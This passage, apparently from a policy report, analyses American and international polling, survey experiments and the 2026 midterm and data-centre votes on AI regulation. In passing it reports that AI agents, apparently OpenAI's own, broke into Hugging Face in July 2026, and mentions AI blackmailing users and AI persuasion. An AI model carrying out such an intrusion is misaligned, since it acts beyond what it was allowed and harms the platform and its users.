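Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that equal strength would have made a fair bargain easier to find in 1946, because neither side would have had to give up a lead or accept a lasting disadvantage. But in the model by Roussel and colleagues, rivals are most tempted to race when they are nearly equal. Both could be right, since equal rivals may find it easiest to write an agreement and also have the most to gain by breaking it. If so, verification would matter most when the United States and China are closest in AI.

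## What opinion polls find

After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, most American polling on AI that autumn was about the break-in. It found that large majorities feared AI and wanted more control over it. Most of those majorities existed before the summer, and some go back to 2023, so the autumn results do not by themselves show the shift in opinion we would expect if a shock can change politics by changing how people see a technology.

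### The polls of autumn 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, asked most directly about extinction and found that 73 percent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned). Even after a summer of news about rogue agents, 52 percent were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more worried about autonomous AI agents. Eighty-six percent wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Only 24 percent had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of those companies, and 45 percent had none.

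The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly, as Labow reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, but only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

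Two other September polls had similar results. In a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults, 55 percent thought slowing AI down would be a good thing and 13 percent a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and they wanted to slow development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

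The exact numbers are less reliable than the general direction. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll from the same month that found half of voters thought AI was moving too fast, 14 points below the AP-NORC figure.

### Did the incidents change minds?

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 percent of adults held that view in February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. AP-NORC found almost the same share, 64 percent, in September. The two polls are not directly comparable, because 16 percent of Pew's respondents were not sure, whereas almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Among people who gave an opinion, the share who said "too fast" was higher in February (75 percent) than in September (65 percent). Different question formats could explain that gap,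 but neither way of counting shows a clear rise after the attack.

Fear of catastrophe looks just as stable. In October 2026, Reuters/Ipsos found that 62 percent of respondents thought AI could endanger humankind, roughly the same as in August 2025. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, the same pollster found that 61 percent of 4,415 adults thought AI could threaten civilisation, according to Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds*.

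Americans' views of AI's everyday effects worsened, mostly before the summer. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026, to 55 percent. By late September it was 53 percent. Over the same year, the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69 to 74 percent, according to trend tables from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Gallup (2026) also found that Americans had become more negative about AI after two years of becoming more positive, and that young adults' views had worsened the most.

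In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of respondents who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, but the rise could be chance. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives the September poll a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was about as precise, the margin of error on the difference is a little over 4 points.

The best way to detect a change of opinion is to survey the same people twice. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed a panel of Americans in February and March and again in the summer, but the second round ended on 19 July, the day before OpenAI found that its own agents had likely carried out the attack. On the available evidence, the incidents mainly confirmed what many people already believed. As with Three Mile Island, the effect was weaker than the simple theory of focusing events predicts.

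### Belief without priority

Even if people's beliefs about AI stay the same, those beliefs would matter more politically if people cared more about the issue. The clearest measure of how much they care comes from before the incidents, when the magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI among their top two.

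This leaves about 2 percent of voters who both expected extinction and put AI at the top. As far as the rounded figures show, people who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a priority. Most of the 6 percent who gave it priority did not expect extinction. They were presumably thinking of jobs, data centres or their children, so even if more voters made AI a priority, they would not necessarily press for rules on loss of control.

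People who tell pollsters they expect extinction may still worry more about prices for several reasons. They may have given a quick answer about something they had never seriously considered, or they may think extinction is decades away or that no politician can prevent it. A truck driver from Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film *Terminator* and said he could do nothing to control where AI went.

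A pollster would have to repeat the question about top issues with a similar sample to know whether AI became a higher priority for the public after July. Most of the later evidence is less direct. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, which shows that they were paying attention but not that they considered AI a top issue.

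Polls about the 2028 presidential election have a similar problem. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81 percent of voters called it essential or important for candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Hart Research polled 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six early-voting states between 26 October and 3 November 2026. Ninety-one percent wanted the party's candidate to have an AI plan, and 88 percent wanted a promise to pass a comprehensive AI law in the first year, according to Segye Ilbo's *美 민주당 지지층, 차기 대선 후보에 "AI 기업 선거자금 거부해야*. A group that supports AI regulation presented the results at a meeting of Democratic strategists. Few people would say a candidate should have no plan for an issue, and these questions didn't make voters weigh AI against health care or the cost of living. The answers suggest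 that candidates will write AI policies, but they give little evidence of whether voters would punish a candidate for breaking a promise.

### Slow, pause, ban or regulate

Wording also affects how many people seem to believe in the danger. In 2026, 73 percent were "concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, while 27 percent thought extinction likely. When Quinnipiac asked people in May 2023 to choose between AI threatening humanity and helping it, 54 percent chose the threat (The Hill, *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*, 2023). A week earlier, Reuters/Ipsos had reported 61 percent using different wording. A legislator who hears that "most Americans fear extinction from AI" should ask which question the claim is based on.

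Support for restrictions varies in the same way. Some of the best-known results date from 2023, when Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* and Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* covered YouGov polls on pausing and slowing AI development. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, commissioned a later survey. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, includes an Ipsos poll in its compilation. Verasight's *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026) describes a survey of 2,840 people on regulation in general.

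Two surveys asked about superintelligence itself. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, which defined superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,500 American adults in total, conducted in 2021 and 2023 mainly to learn whether people think machines can have feelings.

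| Measure | Question | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Prefer slowing AI down to speeding it up (YouGov, 2023) | 72% |
| Slow | Agree that AI development needs to slow down (Ipsos, March 2026) | 66% |
| Slow | Slowing down would be a good thing (Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026) | 55% |
| Pause | Six-month pause on some kinds of AI development (YouGov, April 2023) | Almost 70% |
| Pause | Immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe (Future of Life Institute, 2025) | Just under two-thirds |
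| Stop or slow | Choice of four options on pace (Quinnipiac, September 2026) | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow |
| Not build | Oppose companies building superintelligence (Bryson Gillette, September 2026) | 58% |
| Ban | Ban AI that is smarter than humans (Anthis and colleagues, 2023) | 63% |
| Regulate | Some government regulation (Verasight, April 2026) | 91% |
| Regulate | Significant government regulation (Verasight, April 2026) | 57% |

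The two Ipsos results are 11 points apart, and the lower one came after the incidents. The wording probably accounts for much of the difference. People tend to agree with a statement an interviewer reads to them. The September question instead offered both a good and a bad effect as answers, and about a third of respondents were unsure or gave no answer. The gap between the two results is larger than any change the summer's events seem to have produced.

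The alternatives a poll offers matter even more. Roughly two-thirds of respondents support a pause when it is the only proposal, but only 30 percent chose to stop when they could choose to slow down instead. Many supporters of a pause therefore seem to want some kind of restraint and accept whichever form the pollster offers. AI Policy Institute (2026), an advocacy group that favours regulation, found the same pattern with local data centres, where support for a ban fell from 57 to 38 percent when standards were offered as an alternative.

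People can oppose superintelligence without opposing all AI. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5 percent disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, and 35.6 percent agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create it. People who want nobody to build a system smarter than humans may still want AI to improve translation and cancer screening. Opposing what companies are building is also a milder position than supporting a law against it. Anthis and colleagues asked about bans directly and found even more support for banning sentient AI (69 percent) than for banning smarter-than-human AI. Some of this opposition may therefore come from unease about artificial minds in general and have little to do with safety.

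Polls commissioned by campaigns need extra care, mainly because campaigns choose what to ask. They tend to ask about proposals that are already popular, and they seldom ask how people would feel about the costs. The sponsor itself matters less than one might expect. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive campaign group, asked 2,000 adults whether companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before release, and 76 percent said yes. In its published results, this question follows one about AI helping to develop biological weapons or blackmailing users, which may have made people more cautious. But Quinnipiac, which has no campaign to promote, found 86 percent support for independent safety standards.

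### Party and age

Democrats and Republicans mostly agree on safeguards. The Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 85 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans support a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI. They are also only four points apart on a government test for new AI programs that make critical decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job. But in the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The gap is larger on the measure that President Trump has opposed most openly.

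Party differences can also reverse. In May 2023, with Joe Biden in office, 70 percent of Trump voters and 60 percent of Biden voters saw AI as a threat to humanity. This may be partly because people trust a technology less when the other party oversees it. Republicans who are less keen to slow AI down do not necessarily think it is safe. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) described a poll for a campaign group in which 54 to 60 percent of Republicans in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio agreed that AI could eventually put humanity's survival at risk, compared with 60 to 65 percent of all likely voters in those states.

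The parties disagree more about cooperating with other countries, at least when a poll offers acting independently as an alternative. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) found that 51 percent of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI and 49 percent wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination and six in ten Republicans chose independence. When the Program for Public Consultation asked about a treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs, large majorities in both parties supported it. A president could probably win support for a particular treaty, but opponents could erode that support by presenting the treaty as a loss of independence.

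The evidence on age is contradictory. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 70 percent of people under 30 held that view in an AP-NORC poll, compared with 60 percent of those aged 60 and over. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported the opposite pattern in January, with voters over 65 more likely than those under 30 to think that the use of AI was moving too quickly. In the Fox poll of May 2026, 84 percent of voters aged 65 and over called regulation urgent, compared with 69 percent of those under 30. The AI Policy Institute found a wider gap in concern, at 73 percent of the oldest voters and 41 percent of those aged 18 to 34.

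Young people may have changed their minds during 2026, which would fit Gallup's finding. Or they may dislike the pace of AI, perhaps because they are looking for their first jobs, but not expect government rules to help. The polls also cover different groups, with AP-NORC interviewing all adults and Fox only registered voters. Until one pollster repeats the same question, it would be unwise to predict that support for restrictions will grow or shrink as younger generations replace older ones.

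### Other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about its growing use, compared with a median of 34 percent across all the countries and 16 percent in South Korea. In the same survey, 89 percent of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, but only 44 percent of Americans did.

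Chinese public opinion is the hardest to judge. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* cites an Ipsos survey in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39 percent in the United States. Ipsos notes that its online samples in China and India are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. The question was also about products people already use, so someone could answer favorably and still fear superintelligence. The result gives little reason to expect the Chinese public to press Beijing to slow AI development, but it does not show that they would object if their government agreed to a limit.

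British opinion is closer to American opinion. In a YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI in early 2025, 87 percent supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60 percent supported outlawing smarter-than-human AI. A Eurobarometer survey in the European Union, published in 2025, found that 84 percent thought AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and transparency, while more than 60 percent viewed robots and AI at work favourably. The survey asked about the workplace, so it doesn't show how many Europeans would support limits on AGI.

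### Experts and officials

AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public. Pew surveyed 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 adults in the United States in 2024 and published the results in 2025. Fifty-six percent of the experts and 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The two groups had similar views on regulation, with 56 percent of experts and 58 percent of the public more worried that the government would do too little in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

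Many specialists share the public's more extreme fear, which complicates the idea that the public is frightened only because it does not understand the technology. Reason magazine took roughly that position in 2023, when it described the polls as the latest of many fearful reactions to technological change and blamed science fiction for part of the alarm. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, whereas members of the public who welcomed a slowdown outnumbered those who opposed it by about four to one.

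Grace and colleagues asked for probabilities, while most pollsters ask the public about worry, so the two sets of answers measure different things. Someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance could reasonably call it unlikely and still be "very concerned." Both expert surveys also predate the incidents of 2026.

Surveys of politicians are rarer, and most of the evidence comes from local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, by Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. A majority supported government oversight. Democrats supported it more consistently, but by the second survey, most Republicans did too. Many officials felt poorly informed and unprepared to make decisions about AI. If national legislators feel the same way, they may agree with voters' demands but not know what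 to write into law.

### When restriction has a price

In some polls, people choose between caution and speed in AI development, and large majorities usually choose caution. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent said developing AI safely and responsibly mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23 percent chose staying ahead. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (The Daily Beast, 2025) reports that 77 percent preferred getting AI right slowly and 23 percent preferred developing it quickly with a risk of mistakes.

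These questions are easier than they look. Most people already think AI is moving too fast, so they want the slower development mentioned in Quinnipiac's "even if" clause. And few respondents would choose to be careless. A harder question would mention a particular loss, such as a smaller retirement fund because technology shares had fallen, or a Chinese company with a better model than any American one. Even then, respondents would not lose any money by answering, and they would answer without first seeing six months of advertising from the industry.

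Most Americans also doubt that the government would use new powers well. In January 2026, 63 percent of voters told Fox that they lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. Two-thirds of adults did not expect government policy to ensure that AI is used appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 39 percent trusted neither.

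This distrust makes it hard to tell which institution people want in charge. In Verasight's survey, 43 percent thought AI companies should be responsible for safety, 28 percent the government and 26 percent an independent third party. The AI Policy Institute, however, found that voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 percent. The answers are compatible if people expect companies to make their products safe and the government to set the standard, as with cars. But companies opposed to regulation and campaigners for it could each quote only the result that suits them.

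These polls ask separately about features that a licensing law would combine, including the agency's powers, the cost to companies and the risk that foreign rivals would catch up. Someone who likes the first and dislikes the other two may support or oppose the law, depending on how much each one matters to them. Separate questions cannot measure this, so researchers have also run a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people choose between whole proposals.

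## What survey experiments find

Suppose a poll finds that people who have read about extinction from AI are more worried about AI than people who have not. The reading may have worried them, or worried people may read more about it. An experimenter can separate these explanations by deciding at random who reads what, because any other differences between the groups are then due to chance.

A conjoint experiment applies the same idea to the parts of a policy. Researchers vary the features of each proposal at random, show respondents two proposals at a time and ask which they prefer. One pair might look like this:

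| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the rules | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops them | Technology firms | Government authorities |
| Where they apply | National level | International level |

Nobody can tell from one answer which feature decided it. But over thousands of pairs, safety appears about as often with firms as with governments, and with national rules as with international ones. If respondents choose the safety proposals more often, safety must be influencing their choices.

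### Safety or innovation

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 adults in seven countries pairs of proposals in December 2025. Each respondent judged nine pairs, three each about AI at work, in policing and in war. Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They also preferred governments to technology firms and international rules to national ones, but only by about 3 points each.

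A 12-point gap means that respondents chose about 56 percent of the safety proposals and 44 percent of the innovation proposals. The gap is this small partly because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 percent of pairs. When the aims differed, respondents chose the safety proposal about 60 percent of the time. That is well below the 73 percent of Americans who put safe development above staying ahead of the rest of the world in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, perhaps because respondents in the experiment had other features to consider and because innovation sounds more attractive than staying ahead. Careless answers also pull the result towards 50 percent, and about 39 percent of respondents failed a demanding test of whether they had read a question properly. But the preferences were only slightly stronger among those who passed.

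The experiment also shows that people would accept reliance on firms and national rules in exchange for safety. Proposal 1 in the table gains 12 points for its aim and loses about 6 for this reliance, so on average respondents would choose it about 6 points more often than Proposal 2. An AI company that wants to avoid government rules could take advantage of this by offering its own safety standard.

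People in different countries disagreed more about who should make the rules than about what the rules should aim for:

| Country | Aim | Who develops the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
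| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

Chinese respondents leaned towards safety, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The two leading AI powers are also the only countries in the study where people did not favour international rules. Any agreement to limit AGI would depend mainly on those two governments, and neither would be under much public pressure to sign one. In the United States at least, the public would not block an agreement either, which fits the almost even split Fox News found when it asked about coordinating with other countries.

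The preference for government over firms is less robust than the preference for safety. It was about 4 points stronger in the second set of questions people answered than in the first, which suggests it was close to zero when they started. For AI at work, people showed no clear preference between government and firms.

Respondents who saw AI as risky or unpredictable favoured safety more strongly, but left-right ideology made no difference to respondents' choices. People with high incomes, university degrees and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly, and government authority more strongly, than others did. Many legislators and senior officials come from that group, so they may underestimate how much voters care about safety.

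### Does this carry over to AGI?

None of the proposals concerned AGI, but there are reasons to expect that people would put safety first there too. The preference for safety was about equally strong for work, policing and war, and stronger among people who saw more danger. Respondents also favoured international rules most for war, where harm crosses borders, as it would if people lost control of an AI system.

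Whether people would support any particular law on AGI is much less clear. "People's safety against AI harms" could mean protection from a wrongful arrest, and a rule that prevents one would cost much less than a rule against building AGI, which would be the most valuable product in the world. The survey didn't give the cost of any proposal, and no proposal included a pause, a ban or licensing. Lundgren and Tallberg sensibly limited the proposals to three features so that people could compare them easily, but their results are better evidence of support for a general aim than for a specific policy. They also surveyed people before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

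### Warnings about extinction

Critics often argue that warnings about extinction from AI distract from harms it already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in the first half of 2024. Participants read five headlines with short summaries about AI's existential threats, its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

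The extinction headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale than the control group did. In the next, larger experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher. That difference could easily be chance, and its margin of error includes a fall of up to about 0.2 points. People in every group still thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

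This answers only part of the objection. A respondent can be very concerned about both dangers without having to choose between them, but a newspaper has limited space and a legislature has limited time. An experiment on individual readers cannot show whether hearings about extinction displace hearings about biased hiring software.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly report effects on beliefs about AI. Evidence that such warnings raise support for regulation is weaker. *Effective AI Outreach*, an online post, describes a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned and 80 percent more supportive of federal regulation. But people are poor at judging how much their views have changed, and after reading such material they can guess which answer the organiser hopes for. It would have been better to ask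 participants whether they supported regulation and compare their answers with those of people who had read something else.

A warning can also raise concern without making anyone act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition. Respondents saw messages four at a time from a set of 18 and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and care more about dangers they can relate to their own lives.

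Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. The paper recommends campaigning on jobs and children to build demand for AI rules in general. The survey did not test whether this would work, and voters who care most about jobs or children may not press for rules on loss of control. The ranking may also be out of date, because respondents answered in October 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face.

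### Growth, jobs and China

Voters who hear a warning about AI will usually also hear from people who oppose restrictions. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the argument that restrictions would slow growth. In autumn 2024, the researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and showed all but a control group a statement by an invented politician. In one version, the politician promised higher productivity and new jobs from automation and AI, with policies to promote them. In another, the politician warned of job losses and promised to protect workers. A third, balanced version combined the two.

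Among people who read nothing, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. Reading about the promise of growth lowered this share by 2.6 points, while reading the warning about jobs raised it by 6.7. The balanced statement, which gave both arguments, raised it by 4 points, so the warning seems to have had more influence. That is mildly encouraging for supporters of regulation, although a warning about jobs may work better than one about extinction.

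But people who wanted politicians to do more were not necessarily more willing to act themselves. Battiston and colleagues also let respondents choose a petition on Change.org. The growth statement and the balanced statement each made people about 3 points less willing to sign one, and the warning about jobs had no clear effect. Overall, almost 43 percent said they intended to sign, but only about 3 percent did. The link came at the end of the survey, which may have reduced the number of signatures. Even so, the gap is a reason to be cautious about any poll in which people say what they would do about AI.

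The other common argument against restrictions is that China would win. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report, describes an experiment in which some Americans read an official's call to invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning from Elon Musk or the physicist Stephen Hawking that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The call to stay ahead changed little. Musk's warning caused a 27 percent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. Hawking's warning, which also appealed to common humanity, had no clear effect.

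This result does not show that messages about China are weak. Every participant, including those in the comparison group, had already read that an AI arms race with China was beginning, so the call to stay ahead may have added little. The experiment is also old, and it asked about military investment and cooperation, not rules for AI companies.

A newer poll, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, found that in April 2026 a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it on those terms. But the poll had no randomly chosen group that answered the same question without the mention of China, so it cannot show how much that mention reduced support. The argument that regulation could let China take the lead would probably work best on Republicans. Pew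 Research Center (2026) found in June that 54 percent of them, but only 34 percent of Democrats, thought it important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments measure opinion within minutes of the message. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their respondents again a couple of months later and found no remaining differences in policy views between those who had read different statements. With a sample of that size, they could have missed an effect of 2 or 3 points, but they would probably have detected the original effect of the warning about jobs.

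The effect of an argument fades even when it is tailored to the listener. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) covers persuasion on subjects other than AI risk. Conversations with an AI system initially had an effect of 12.9 points, which fell to 1.9 points when the researchers contacted the same people again. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

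Participants in these experiments received a message only once. A political campaign repeats its message for months, and a serious accident brings weeks of news coverage, so either could change opinion for longer than the experiments suggest. Opponents of regulation can repeat their message too. The results do suggest that one widely read article or television interview is unlikely to create lasting demand for rules on AGI.

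### A lecture at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence an extinction threat. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded, and their median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent.

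The change was smaller than those figures suggest. People chose from ranges such as 40 to 60 percent, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range, so the median could only move in large steps. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people gave the same answer both times.

The audience was also unusual. People who spend an evening at a lecture with that title are more likely than most to take the idea seriously, and they put the risk at 50 percent before it began. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers a similar question in 2023, the median answer was 5 percent. The Harvard result is therefore weak evidence of how ordinary voters would respond to the same arguments.

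The surveys do not show how much the lecture changed attendees' minds, because there was no control group. Some attendees may have raised their estimates because they had just spent an hour thinking about the question, or because they felt they were expected to. Forty people completed only the first survey, and some of them may have skipped the second because they disliked the talk. Kestin and Soares calculate that the data are thousands of times more likely if upward changes really were more common than downward ones. This makes chance a poor explanation, but it does not rule out the others. If more people had wanted to come than the room could hold, the organisers could have given out seats by lottery and surveyed those who missed out as a control group.

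Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and people who were surprised by what they heard in the talk may have been more inclined to say they had known little before.

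### Citizens who deliberate

In a deliberative poll, organisers give a cross-section of the public balanced information and time to discuss it, and compare their opinions before and after. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes one held in October 2025 with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The organisers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people, a comparison the Harvard study lacks. But participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about people in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. The law does not cover generative AI or AGI.

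Citizens' assemblies go further and ask participants to write recommendations. Forty residents of French-speaking Switzerland agreed on 20 proposals in November 2025, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* reports that the prominent concerns were cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day meeting of 99 people in spring 2026 that led to recommendations on skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight.

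None of these events was about loss of control, so they don't show whether people who spent a weekend hearing the case for and against a pause on AGI would support one more or less than people who answer a pollster in a few seconds.

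## What voters, campaigners and companies have done

Americans could act on what they had been telling pollsters about AI when they voted in the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026, less than four months after AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They also took six governorships from Republicans. Any federal AI law in the next two years will still need either President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to reach the two-thirds majority in each chamber that overrides a veto.

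Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 23 percent of voters in an NBC News exit poll called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Lau and colleagues conclude that voters appear to have given legislators a mandate on AI. But a voter can call several issues crucial, and when NBC asked in October for the single most important issue facing the country, only 3 percent named AI data centres, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). In Wisconsin, 10 percent of voters put data centres among their top two issues, according to Straight Arrow's *Data centers could define the midterms. Just look at Texas* (2026).

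Reason argues that the 3 percent understates the issue, because anger about data centres adds to a wider anger about prices, and more voters named the cost of living than anything else. If that is right, many of the 56 percent would have been thinking about their electricity bills.

### The local votes on data centres

In April 2026, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed five local measures on data centres for the whole year. By November there were dozens. For election day alone, Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026) gives 44, Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives 45, and WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) gives 47 nationwide.

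In Ohio, for example, someone counting the votes related to data centres could reasonably arrive at 18, 21 or 25. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists 21 measures in 18 places, because the city of Wilmington voted separately on four pieces of land. It also lists four votes to remove local officials who had supported data centres, which would bring the total to 25.

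By the best-supported national count, voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data centres in November 2026, and 40 of the results went against the industry. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (National Law Review, 2026) gives this as the completed count. It is consistent with Ballotpedia's full-year count, reported in *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026), of 47 measures decided, 46 of them in favour of limits. The other six match the six measures that Common Dreams says voters decided before election day, all in favour of limits. The one exception in November was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, which rejected an extra review of large industrial projects.

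The most common type of measure, especially in the Midwest, capped a data centre's electricity demand, usually at 25 megawatts, which excludes the largest AI facilities but allows ordinary ones. Others paused construction for a limited time or required voters to approve large projects. Few banned data centres of every size. Most projects in Ohio that already have permits will go ahead, according to WVXU.

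These votes also involved few people. *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues, counted about 266,000 votes while some places were still reporting, with 77 percent in favour of restrictions. Many of the towns voted because a developer wanted to build there or nearby, so they are not a cross-section of the country. But broader polls also found opposition. In the NBC exit poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

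### Were people voting on the risk from AGI?

The simplest explanation for the local results is that people did not want a huge, noisy building nearby that might raise their bills. The reasons residents gave WVXU included electricity prices, noise, pollution and water use. Angela Huffman, who helped organise the opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, said she did not oppose AI in general.

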